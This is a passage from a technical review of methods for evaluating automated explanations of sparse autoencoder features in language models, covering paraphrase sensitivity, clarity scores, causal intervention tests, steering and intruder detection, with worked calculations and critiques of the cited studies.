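| Number of features | 3,072 / 6,144 / 12,288 | 0.575 / 0.589 / 0.570 |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while the number of features had little effect. But a higher $k$ improved reconstruction, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction error would produce the least sensitive features.

The proposed mechanism is competition at the cutoff. Suppose that $k=2$ and three features have scores of 9.0, 4.1 and 4.0. The second feature is active by a margin of 0.1. If a paraphrase raises the third score to 4.2, the second feature becomes inactive even though its own score has not changed. In general, a feature with margin $m$ drops out when the paraphrase changes the margin by some amount $\eta$ below $-m$. If $\eta$ is roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

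$$P(\text{drop}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-m-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Features with thin margins should drop out most often.

Features that are only slightly above the activation cutoff are more likely to drop out when the text is paraphrased. Huang and colleagues sorted about 38,000 cases of an active feature into eight equal groups by how far the activation was above the cutoff. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. The same trend appeared in a JumpReLU SAE, where the drop rate fell from 61.8% near a feature's learned threshold to 1.5% far above it.

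A drop rate of 94% is too high to be explained by paraphrases simply reshuffling features that were nearly tied. If paraphrases moved margins up as often as down, $\mu$ would be zero and no group could lose more than half of its features. To lose 94%, the average margin has to fall by about one and a half standard deviations. The features closest to the cutoff fell from an average rank of 120 to 156, well past the cutoff of 128. Many of them had probably made the cutoff only because of incidental wording in the original text, so losing them need not mean that the SAE stopped capturing the meaning.

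The effect of $k$ could also be partly a matter of averaging. Going from $k=32$ to $k=128$ admits up to 96 weaker features per text. If the first 32 survive a paraphrase 90% of the time and the other 96 survive 40% of the time, the average falls to

$$\frac{32\times 0.9 + 96\times 0.4}{128} = 0.525,$$

although no feature has become less reliable. The experiment shows that a larger active set contains more fragile members, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

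To repair the problem, Huang and colleagues added a penalty during training. Let $S$ be the set of features active on the original text and $a'_i$ the score of feature $i$ on the paraphrase. Let $B$ be a smoothed average of the paraphrase scores just below the cutoff. The penalty is

$$\lambda\,\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in S}\;\max\big(0,\;\gamma-(a'_i-B)\big),$$

so the SAE pays whenever a feature from the original text fails to beat these competitors by at least $\gamma$. On 1,712 pairs that had played no part in choosing the settings, sensitivity for rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error barely changed. A blunter penalty, which widened the gap at the cutoff on every text, lowered sensitivity and made the error four times as large.

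The repair worked less well on other models, raising sensitivity by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowering it by 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B. A control also weakens the result on GPT-2. A rare feature that was active on a text was also active on a paraphrase of that text 69.0% of the time, and on a paraphrase of an unrelated text 45.2% of the time. The repair raised these rates by 6.5 and 5.5 points respectively, so most of the gain seems to come from features being active on more text in general, rather than from features following the meaning more closely.

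It is odd for a feature active on at most 5% of tokens to be active on 45% of unrelated texts. This probably happened because Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors over all the tokens of a text, up to 64, before applying an SAE trained on single tokens. Averaging can remove a feature that is active on one word and activate features that respond to what all texts have in common. The "rare" features in the comparison also exclude those active on less than 0.5% of tokens, which make up about three quarters of the 11,892 features that were ever active in the main SAE.

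These choices may explain why Tian and colleagues found the reverse on both settings, with sensitivity falling as the number of features grew and rising with the number active per token. They counted a text as a success if the feature was active on any token, without averaging across tokens, and they included features active only about once in 100,000 tokens. Most explanations describe what a feature does on single tokens, so this design is closer to what a reader of an explanation needs to know. The dependence on margin is still useful, because it means that rewording usually removes weak activations but not strong ones. An explanation written from the strongest examples can therefore be reliable for strong activations but uninformative about weaker ones.

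*Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests small input changes chosen to alter which features are active, rather than harmless changes such as paraphrases. It reports that these changes usually succeed, with little effect on the language model's own activations. Such worst cases don't show how often features fail on ordinary text, but they matter for monitoring a model through its features, because the explanations could change while the model's activations stayed almost the same.

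### Separating the ways an explanation can fail

When a feature is silent on text that fits its explanation, the explanation may be at fault. *FADE*, the framework that includes the purity score, has two further scores that help to locate such faults. For clarity, a language model writes passages from the explanation. Let $p$ be the chance that one of them activates the feature more strongly than a random natural passage does. Clarity is then $|2p-1|$, which is 0 if the written passages are no different from random ones and 1 if the feature separates them perfectly. Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural passages, comparing those that a language model rates as clearly expressing the concept with those it rates as lacking it. (A fourth score, faithfulness, concerns the effect on the model's output.)

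Puri and colleagues give examples of explanations that fail in different ways. One feature is active on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Passages written from that explanation are presumably about clothing, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural passages that activate the feature strongly do contain the word. A second feature is active on "each" but also on many unrelated words, which lowers both clarity and purity. A third explanation gets the feature's main concept right but omits its other meanings, and this omission shows up only in purity. A fourth is so broad that both responsiveness and purity are lower.

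Detection and simulation would struggle to find the "belt" error, since natural text that activates the feature fits the explanation. Clarity finds it because it starts from the explanation. For SAE features, it is also close to a measure of sensitivity. Suppose that a share $s$ of the written passages activates the feature, that random passages never do, and that ties count as half. Then

$$p = s + \tfrac12(1-s), \qquad 2p-1 = s .$$

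A clarity of 0.3 would mean that about 30% of the passages written from the explanation activate the feature.

Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B for each setting. They compared the explanations stored on Neuronpedia with new ones from their own prompt:

| Explanations | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
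| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Clarity was the lowest of the three in every row and fell the most in the larger SAE. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to state. They had used *FADE* to improve their own prompt, so some of the prompt's lead over Neuronpedia may reflect that tuning.

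The clarity figures are far below the sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 that Tian and colleagues measured, without using explanations, for SAEs with 65,000 features. The two studies used different layers, and Tian and colleagues had excluded half of the features. But even if all the excluded features had a sensitivity of zero, the average would be about 0.46, well above the 0.29 for Neuronpedia's explanations. So the explanations probably account for a good part of the features' failure to activate in that row. Puri and colleagues' own explanations also reached 0.46, so for them the comparison can't settle how much of the failure is due to the explanation and how much to the feature.

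SAE features had lower clarity than Gemma's own neurons (0.57 against 0.67) but scored better on responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues conclude that precise explanations are harder to write for SAE features. That may be right, but the clarity formula favors neurons. A neuron has some activation on nearly every passage, so a slight but consistent difference is enough for high clarity, whereas an SAE feature that stays at zero adds nothing to its score.

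Better explainers produced clearer explanations. On the smaller SAE, average clarity was 0.39 with Llama-3.2-1B as the explainer and 0.61 with GPT-4o. Adding twenty worked examples to the prompt raised it from 0.53 to 0.61. Showing the explainer fifty activating passages instead of five raised it only from 0.56 to 0.60, which makes sense because activating passages don't show where a feature is inactive.

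### Counterexamples that resemble the activating text

To find the limits of what activates a feature, an explainer needs passages that don't activate it but could easily be mistaken for ones that do. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) find these by searching for non-activating sentences that are similar to the activating ones. They argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and fail to account for features having several meanings.

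The "stop" feature shows what such sentences add. With random silent passages, the overly broad explanation "the word stop" can score 1.0. If eight of ten silent passages instead contain phrases such as "bus stop" and "stop sign", a scorer that accepts every activating passage also wrongly accepts those eight, and its balanced accuracy falls to

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{2}{10}\right) = 0.6 .$$

An explanation that names the words before "stop" would still score 1.0. The harder test therefore distinguishes two explanations that score the same on the easy test. Because the harder test deliberately overrepresents difficult passages, the 0.6 doesn't estimate how well the explanation would do on ordinary text, and scores from the two kinds of test aren't comparable.

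Ma and colleagues then use the failures to revise the explanation. Their explainer works through a tree of successive refinements and writes the explanation as a list of components instead of one phrase. For the "stop" feature, the list could have separate components for "stop" after "don't" and "stop" after "won't". They report that the tree and the list format each improved explanations, and that the similar sentences exposed biases in existing methods.

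In 2024, EleutherAI proposed using a related kind of difficult passage, text that activates other features whose decoder directions are close to the tested feature's. When a large SAE has split one concept into several features, this tests whether an explanation fits its own feature better than it fits the neighbouring features.

Many published explanations would fail such a test. McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 human-annotated features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. On average, 3.07 features shared each annotation, and 82.1% of features had the same annotation as at least one other. A scorer that sees only the annotation has to make the same predictions for every feature that shares it. If three features share the explanation "deadlines" and no two are ever active on the same passage, their average sensitivity to deadlines can't exceed one third, even if every passage about deadlines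 activates one of them.

Researchers can have a language model write counterexamples instead of searching for them. *SAGE* (2025) does this in a loop. One model proposes explanations, another writes text to test them, a third examines the resulting activations, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each explanation. *SAGE* reports more accurate explanations than existing methods. But because the test text depends on the current explanation, the loop could miss a use of the feature that no explanation has mentioned, such as "stop" after "won't".

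Counterexamples matter most when an explanation is ambitious. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, test features that supposedly represent reasoning by inserting tokens into other text and by having a language model write counterexamples. If inserting "therefore" into a cake recipe activates such a feature, "reasoning" overstates what the feature detects.

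## Testing explanations by changing a feature's activation

Inserting "therefore" into a recipe can show that a feature responds to the wrong text, but not what the feature does once active. To test this, researchers change the feature's activation while the model runs and compare what the model writes with and without the change.

### What activates a feature and what it does

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is most active in sentences about competition in business and finance. Increasing its activation makes the model produce more words about war. An explanation written from the activating text would be something like "business competition", while one written from the output would be "war". Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two explanations, but neither could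 be guessed from the other.

Such a mismatch is not surprising in a model that predicts the next token, since a feature active on "bidding" may help make "war" more likely. An SAE also allows it because a feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ. Causal tests cover the decoder direction, which autointerp does not. Shuffling the decoder directions left the autointerp score unchanged in Chanin's audit, but it would change the outcome of almost any experiment that strengthens a feature.

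Some features are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the contexts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b that makes the model write words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6. The feature activates where a word about reputation is likely to come next. Its effect can be described in one word, but describing all the contexts that activate it would require explaining how the model predicts that such a word comes next.

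### Swapping activations between two sentences

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used a method called an interchange intervention to test whether the neurons that GPT-4 linked to a concept affect how the model uses that concept. Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years". The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers record the neuron's activation on the first sentence, then run the model on the second and replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value. If the model relies on that neuron for the year in this task, it should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

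A single neuron usually has little effect by itself, so the researchers swapped the activations of groups of neurons. For each of several concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6%, and so on up to all of them. They counted how often the answer changed as expected across 256 pairs of sentences. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons and with the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test sentences.

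On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had about as much effect as random ones. Number neurons had more effect than random ones, but far less than those chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So a minority of neurons carried much of the information, and the explanations mostly failed to identify them. The correlation method had the advantage of seeing the test sentences, but that doesn't explain why the explanations did no better than random choice on most tasks.

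The researchers tried only two tasks per concept, so the same neurons might still matter in others. They also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that neurons are poor units as well as poorly explained ones. SAE features could be better units and have better explanations. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on the RAVEL editing test, which swaps feature activations in a similar way but doesn't involve explanations.

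### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues designed a causal score for explanations of SAE features. For each feature, the procedure runs as follows:

1. They sample 40 passages that activate the feature, from weakly to strongly, and cut each one off at the first token on which the feature is active.
2. On ten of the passages, they strengthen the feature at the last token and list the next tokens whose probabilities rise most. Llama 3.1 8B reads these lists and writes a short explanation, such as "numbers".
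3. On the other 30, the model under study writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened.
4. A scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, reads each resulting passage and then a sentence saying that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. It calculates how probable the explanation is as the end of that sentence.

If $z$ is the explanation, the score is the average of

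$$\log p(z\mid \text{strengthened text}) - \log p(z\mid \text{normal text}).$$

Suppose the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after text generated with the feature strengthened and 0.004 after text generated normally. The difference in log probability is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. An explanation unrelated to the effect should score around zero.

A strong enough push makes any feature easy to explain, because the model may end up repeating one word whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the strength for each feature until it changes the next-token probabilities by a fixed average amount. They measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

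$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)},$$

where $p$ holds the normal probabilities and $p'$ those after the intervention. If two tokens were equally likely and the intervention moves them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b, SAE features scored higher than the features of a completely random SAE, especially when Paulo and colleagues intervened more strongly. The explanations also scored higher than the same explanations shuffled among features, so the scorer was responding to the match between explanation and text. Average scores rose towards later layers, probably because these are closer to the output, but random features had no describable effect even there.

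Features in early layers scored low throughout, probably because their effects pass through many later layers and depend on the context, so the resulting changes share no theme that an explainer could name in a word or two. The low scores don't mean that early features have no effect, since the procedure equalises the change in probabilities.

Intervention scores had little correlation with fuzzing scores, and at layer 32 the correlation was slightly negative. Many features that researchers would have dismissed using ordinary autointerp had clear effects on the output. But the two scores were for different explanations of each feature. The fuzzing score was for an explanation written from activating text, and the intervention score was for one written from the output. The result therefore shows that features whose activating text is easy to describe don't especially tend to have effects that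 are easy to describe. It doesn't establish whether an explanation with a high fuzzing score predicts its feature's effect on the output.

### Explanations built from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues put the same explanations through both kinds of test. They compared the usual explanations, which are written from text that activates the feature and are mostly stored on Neuronpedia, with two kinds written from the output.

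The first kind, VocabProj, does not require running the model on any text. It multiplies the feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{v}$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. GPT-4o mini then writes an explanation from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The second kind, TokenChange, is a real intervention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed the feature at a high value while the model read 32 random passages, and gave the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. By their estimate for Gemma-2 2B, both methods need over a hundred times less computation than collecting activating text.

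For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the explanation and five that should not. The explanation passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. For the output test, the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the feature strengthened or weakened. GPT-4o mini read the explanation and three sets of twelve continuations, then chose the set that seemed to match. One set came from this feature and two came from other features picked at random, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

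On SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, the usual explanations passed the output test 49% of the time, against about 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. To see what 49% means, suppose that the judge always chooses correctly when an explanation describes the feature's effect and guesses when it doesn't. If a share $q$ of the explanations describe the effect, then

$$q + \tfrac13(1-q) = 0.49, \qquad q \approx 0.24 .$$

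Under this rough model, explanations based on activating text describe what the feature does to the output in about one case in four, and VocabProj explanations do so in about one in three. The usual explanations are therefore better than the neuron results might have suggested, but they are still wrong or uninformative about the output for most features.

On the input test, however, explanations from activating text did better than either output-based kind. Combining the sources worked best on both tests. Adding the VocabProj tokens to the activating text raised the pass rate on the input test from about 57% to 67%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect this is partly because longer, more detailed explanations give the sentence writer more chances to use a word that activates the feature. On the output test, the best combinations reached about 66% for residual-stream features and 45% to 50% for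 features from the feedforward layers. By the same calculation as before, 66% means that the explanation described the effect in about half of the cases.

They also compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 SAE features. The explanations were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output-based explanation was a more general version of the other, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. These figures cover explanations that had passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower among features in general.

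Output-based explanations can suggest what activates a feature with no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never been active in Neuronpedia's data and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, built from the two methods' tokens and explanations. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the residual-stream features, but for only 9% of those from the feedforward layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and a single token. This context is very unusual, so it is unclear how much the results apply to ordinary text.

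VocabProj and TokenChange can only describe effects that show up as particular words. A feature that tracks position in a text, for example, has no natural list of promoted tokens. The output test has a similar bias, because the judge looks for a theme in a few short continuations.

### Autointerp scores and steering

One practical use of knowing what a feature does is steering, which means strengthening the feature to push the model's writing towards a concept. If interpretability scores measured something about a feature's role, SAEs with higher scores should be better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this on 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, and each had about 16,000 features.

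The researchers measured interpretability with SAEBench's score, averaged over 100 features per SAE. To measure steering, they added each feature's decoder direction to the model's activations while the model followed everyday instructions. GPT-4o mini gave the resulting text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is zero if any rating is zero, so fluent, relevant text that leaves out the concept scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1)=1.5$.

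Across all 90 SAEs, the two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.298 means the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was positive for each model, ranging from 0.22 to 0.46. It was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative among those with 520 or more, though each of these groups had only 15 SAEs.

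Almost all the steering failed. The average score for Gemma-2-2B was 0.133, and the lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at least 87% of the texts scored zero. One reason is probably that the judge looked for the concept in the feature's ordinary explanation, which was written from text that activates the feature. If a feature explained as "business competition" made the model write about war, it would score zero however strongly it steered. Some of the explanations were also odd goals for steering, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts". The scores therefore depend on both the usefulness of the SAE features and the accuracy of their input-based explanations, and a low score could be due to either.

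### Choosing features that steer

Many features do little when strengthened, so researchers have looked for ways to identify the ones that work. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature an output score, which measures how well its effect on the model's predictions agrees with the tokens that its direction should promote. Dropping features with low output scores increased how often the model wrote words related to the concept, even in later layers. They compared this with dropping random sets of the same size, which shows that the choice of features made the difference. How well a feature's activations match a behaviour is a weaker guide to steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores for this match does not give the best steering.

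The researchers behind the study of 90 SAEs proposed another measure. They strengthened each feature tenfold after the phrase "From my experience," and recorded how much the log-probability of the most likely next token changed. If the top probability goes from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is $\ln 3\approx 1.1$. This measure ignores which token becomes likely, so it selects features with large effects whether or not their explanations are right. The average steering scores were:

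| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, although the averages in the table imply about 30%.

The last row may also be too high. The researchers formed several subsets of features for each SAE, some with as few as one to five features in each direction of change, tested them for steering, and kept the best. This selection tends to inflate the reported score, because some subsets do well by chance. If the selection measure were useless and single features had steering scores with a mean of 0.133 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of five random features would have a standard deviation of $0.3/\sqrt5\approx 0.13$. The best of ten independent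 averages would typically be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, at about 0.34, which is more than the 0.328 they report for Gemma-2-2B. The standard deviation of 0.3 is a guess, and the real subsets overlapped, which weakens the effect. But chance could account for a good part of the gain, and testing the winning subsets on fresh instructions would show how much.

After selection, the link with interpretability seemed to disappear, with a correlation of −0.069 (interval −0.20 to 0.07). The researchers conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. Their analysis doesn't support that, because it correlates interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection, and the two can rank SAEs differently. Suppose selection raises the steering score of the more interpretable of two SAEs from 0.20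 to 0.40, and the other's from 0.10 to 0.30. The first still steers better, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%. The interpretability score is also an average over 100 features of the SAE, most of which the selection discarded. It remains unknown whether the features that steer well have better or worse explanations than the rest.

### How hard to push

Every steering result also depends on strength. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that did not respond at any tested strength was 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model and 46% at layer 36. This is compatible with Paulo and colleagues' finding that later features have more explainable effects, because they raised the strength until every feature changed the output by the same amount. A feature that needed a very high strength therefore counted the same as one that needed a low strength. With a fixed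 range of strengths, a feature that needs more than the maximum appears inert.

Changing a feature's activation too much degrades the text the model generates. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised their KL targets from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 1, the test results stayed similar but the text became more degenerate. The study of 90 SAEs handled the choice of strength well, by picking the best of six strengths on five instructions and then scoring the feature on five others.

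Fixing the size of the effect makes features comparable, but it doesn't keep their activations within the normal range. For example, a feature might usually have an activation of 6 and add 0.05 to the log-odds of "war" for each unit of activation. In ordinary text, it would multiply the odds by $e^{0.3}\approx 1.35$, raising a probability of 1% to about 1.3%. At an activation of 60, it would multiply them by $e^{3}\approx 20$, raising the same probability to 17%. A judge would easily connect the text generated at 60 with war, but could hardly notice the effect at 6. Both tests would measure a real causal effect, but the model normally produces only the smaller one.

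Removing a feature where it is naturally active, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their apostrophe feature, comes closer to testing its ordinary role. This test works best when the explanation names a specific token to check, such as the "s" after an apostrophe. For an explanation like "war", a drop in probability from 1.3% to 1% is too small to detect in a dozen short continuations, so the test would have to compare the model's probabilities directly.

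## Judging features with people, agents or no explanation

Most of the tests so far, including the causal ones, score a written explanation of a feature. When the score is low, the feature may respond to nothing coherent, the explainer may have missed what it responds to, or the scorer may have failed to apply a good explanation. We can't tell which from the score alone.

Explainers and scorers can both cause low scores. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, agents that tested and revised their explanations predicted the activations of hard-to-interpret SAE features 7.7% more accurately than current methods did. One feature that the researchers had found opaque turned out to be active on tokens that express conceptual parallelism. A scorer can fail simply because it has too few tokens for its answer. Jedryszek and Crook first limited their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 16 tokens. On 20 control cases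 based on known amino acids, it was right 17% of the time, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. With 512 tokens, it was right 97% of the time.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, add that the result depends on how finely one divides concepts and on the text used for testing. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so researchers can't use one to determine which part failed. They can, however, remove the explanation and see whether the feature still looks incoherent.

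### Finding the passage that does not belong

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call a feature interpretable if a person can tell activating passages from silent ones, whether or not anyone can put the difference into words. Their main test, intruder detection, has five steps:

1. They collect 32-token passages that activate the feature and sort them by activation strength into ten groups, called deciles.
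2. They pick a decile at random and draw four passages from it.
3. They add an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one.
4. They mark the active tokens in the four passages. In the intruder they mark random tokens, as many as the other passages have on average, rounded down.
5. The judge, a person or a language model, sees the five passages as a numbered list and names the intruder.

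The feature's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles. Guessing gives 20%. For a deadline feature, the marked words in the four passages might be "Friday", "midnight", "June" and "noon", each the time by which something must happen. The marked word in the intruder might be "the", in a sentence about trains.

The randomly placed marks can give the intruder away by position alone, as Jedryszek and Crook showed for protein sequences.

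### Comparing passages with an embedding model

Intruder detection needs a capable language model. Paulo and Belrose's cheaper alternative, example embedding scoring, uses a small model that turns each passage into a vector, so that similar passages get similar vectors. They take $n$ activating passages $\mathbf{e}^+_i$ from one decile and $n$ silent passages $\mathbf{e}^-_i$, then measure how much closer a further passage $\mathbf{q}$ is to the first set than to the second:

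$$s(\mathbf{q}) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}^+_i) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}^-_i).$$

If a new passage about rent has cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 with two activating passages, and 0.3 and 0.1 with two silent ones, then $s = 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. Computing $s$ with many activating and silent passages as $\mathbf{q}$ gives the feature's AUC.

The first version of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used a standard embedding model with 22 million parameters. The model's scores correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder scores, probably because such a model can't interpret the marks around active tokens. For the 2026 version, Paulo and Belrose trained a larger embedding model on this kind of task, and the correlation reached 0.78, compared with 0.42 without that training.

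The extra training still depended on explanations, though, because the training passages came from about 300 features that had already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The embedding model may therefore have learned to favour the kinds of feature that score well on those two measures.

### How people and models did

The main experiments used SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, with TopK SAEs of about 32,000 features on four of its feedforward layers. The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves. Across 105 features, with 10 to 20 trials for most of them, human accuracy averaged 64%, and 78% for the strongest activations. If a judge either sees the pattern or guesses, then with $q$ as the share of trials in which they see it,

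$$q + 0.2\,(1-q) = 0.64, \qquad q = 0.55 .$$

So on this rough model they saw the pattern in slightly more than half of the trials.

A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Paulo and Belrose consider only the features below 30% uninterpretable. About half the features fall in between, and 15 trials determine a typical feature's accuracy only to within about 12 percentage points.

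Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, QwQ 32b and Llama 3.1 70b were nearly as close to the human scores, with ordinary correlations of 0.76 to 0.80. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8b had a correlation of only 0.52 and an accuracy of 27%, so most features would have looked incoherent with it as the judge. People generally found features more interpretable than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this as a sign that the models aren't using convoluted patterns that people can't see.

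They also compared these scores with the standard ones. The correlations across the 105 features were:

| | Intruder, people | Intruder, model | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, people | – | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Intruder, model | 0.75 | – | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Example embedding | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

Fuzzing agrees with human judgement much better than detection does, and the same ordering holds for model judges on SAEs from Gemma 2 9b and on a related kind of network from Pythia-160M. This matters for SAEBench, whose autointerp score resembles detection. But part of the agreement may come from marked tokens, which the judge sees in fuzzing and intruder detection but not in detection. A feature with an easily recognised token therefore has an advantage in the first two, and any cue in the marks, like those Chen found in fuzzing data, could raise both scores.

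In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength, and Llama 3.1 70b has to pick it out. If a feature were either on or off for a single concept, the model could only guess, and would be right 20% of the time. It found a weak passage among the strongest ones 51% of the time. Its accuracy fell to about 13% when it had to find a strong passage among weak ones, perhaps because the strong passage looked like the most typical example. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features vary in degree, have more than one meaning, or both.

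### Coherence without context

Intruder detection can give a high score for a very simple pattern. In Jedryszek and Crook's protein experiment, a rule that only compared which amino acids were marked found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, slightly more often than the judge. Of the 17 features that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common marked amino acid was the same as in the other passages, the judge did no better than guessing. The prompt probably made this worse by telling the judge to start from the amino acid.

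The same shortcut works with text. If a feature is active only on "vegetables", four passages have that word marked and the intruder almost certainly has a different word marked. A random network's "vegetables" feature should therefore do as well in intruder detection as it did in fuzzing, so the problem that Heap and colleagues found probably remains without the explanation.

The protein results also show that a feature's coherence does not always match the correctness of its explanation. Jedryszek and Crook had the same model describe each feature in a separate step, then checked the descriptions against a database of protein annotations. Of the 17 features that passed the intruder test, 16 had a description containing a checkable claim about context, such as "zinc-binding site". The annotations supported 11 of these claims. The other five were either wrong or impossible to confirm with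 so little data. One feature narrowly failed the test even though the annotations supported its description as a zinc-binding feature.

The test also does not check where a feature is inactive. Ten of the 17 features were active on at most 18% of the occurrences of their preferred amino acid, the kind of low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured in language models.

### An agent and human experts

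If explanations are the weak point, a better explainer should raise the scores. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this with an agent and with human experts. They began by checking explanations from delphi, EleutherAI's standard pipeline, for the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. A good explanation, by their criteria, had to cover most activations, be short, survive edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen explanations (38%) failed:

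| Failure | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described the input when the output mattered more | 7 | Missed that the feature anticipates a word about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words where 14 would do |

Half of these failures concern output effects or readability, which standard autointerp isn't designed to measure. Only nine of the 50 explanations (18%) failed to describe what activates the feature.

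The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that also wrote and scored delphi's explanations. It could look at activations of every strength, write sentences to test a hypothesis, try to break its own explanation, steer the model with the feature, and call the scorer to see how its current explanation was doing. This cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. The human experts used Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and steer. On the 27 features with explanations from all three, the mean scores were:

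| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |

The embedding score measures whether an explanation's vector is closer to passages that activate the feature than to passages that don't. Averaged over all three scores, the results are 67.6% for people, 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi. The post's summary gives 58% for people, but that is the human detection score alone.

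### Why the human explanations scored low

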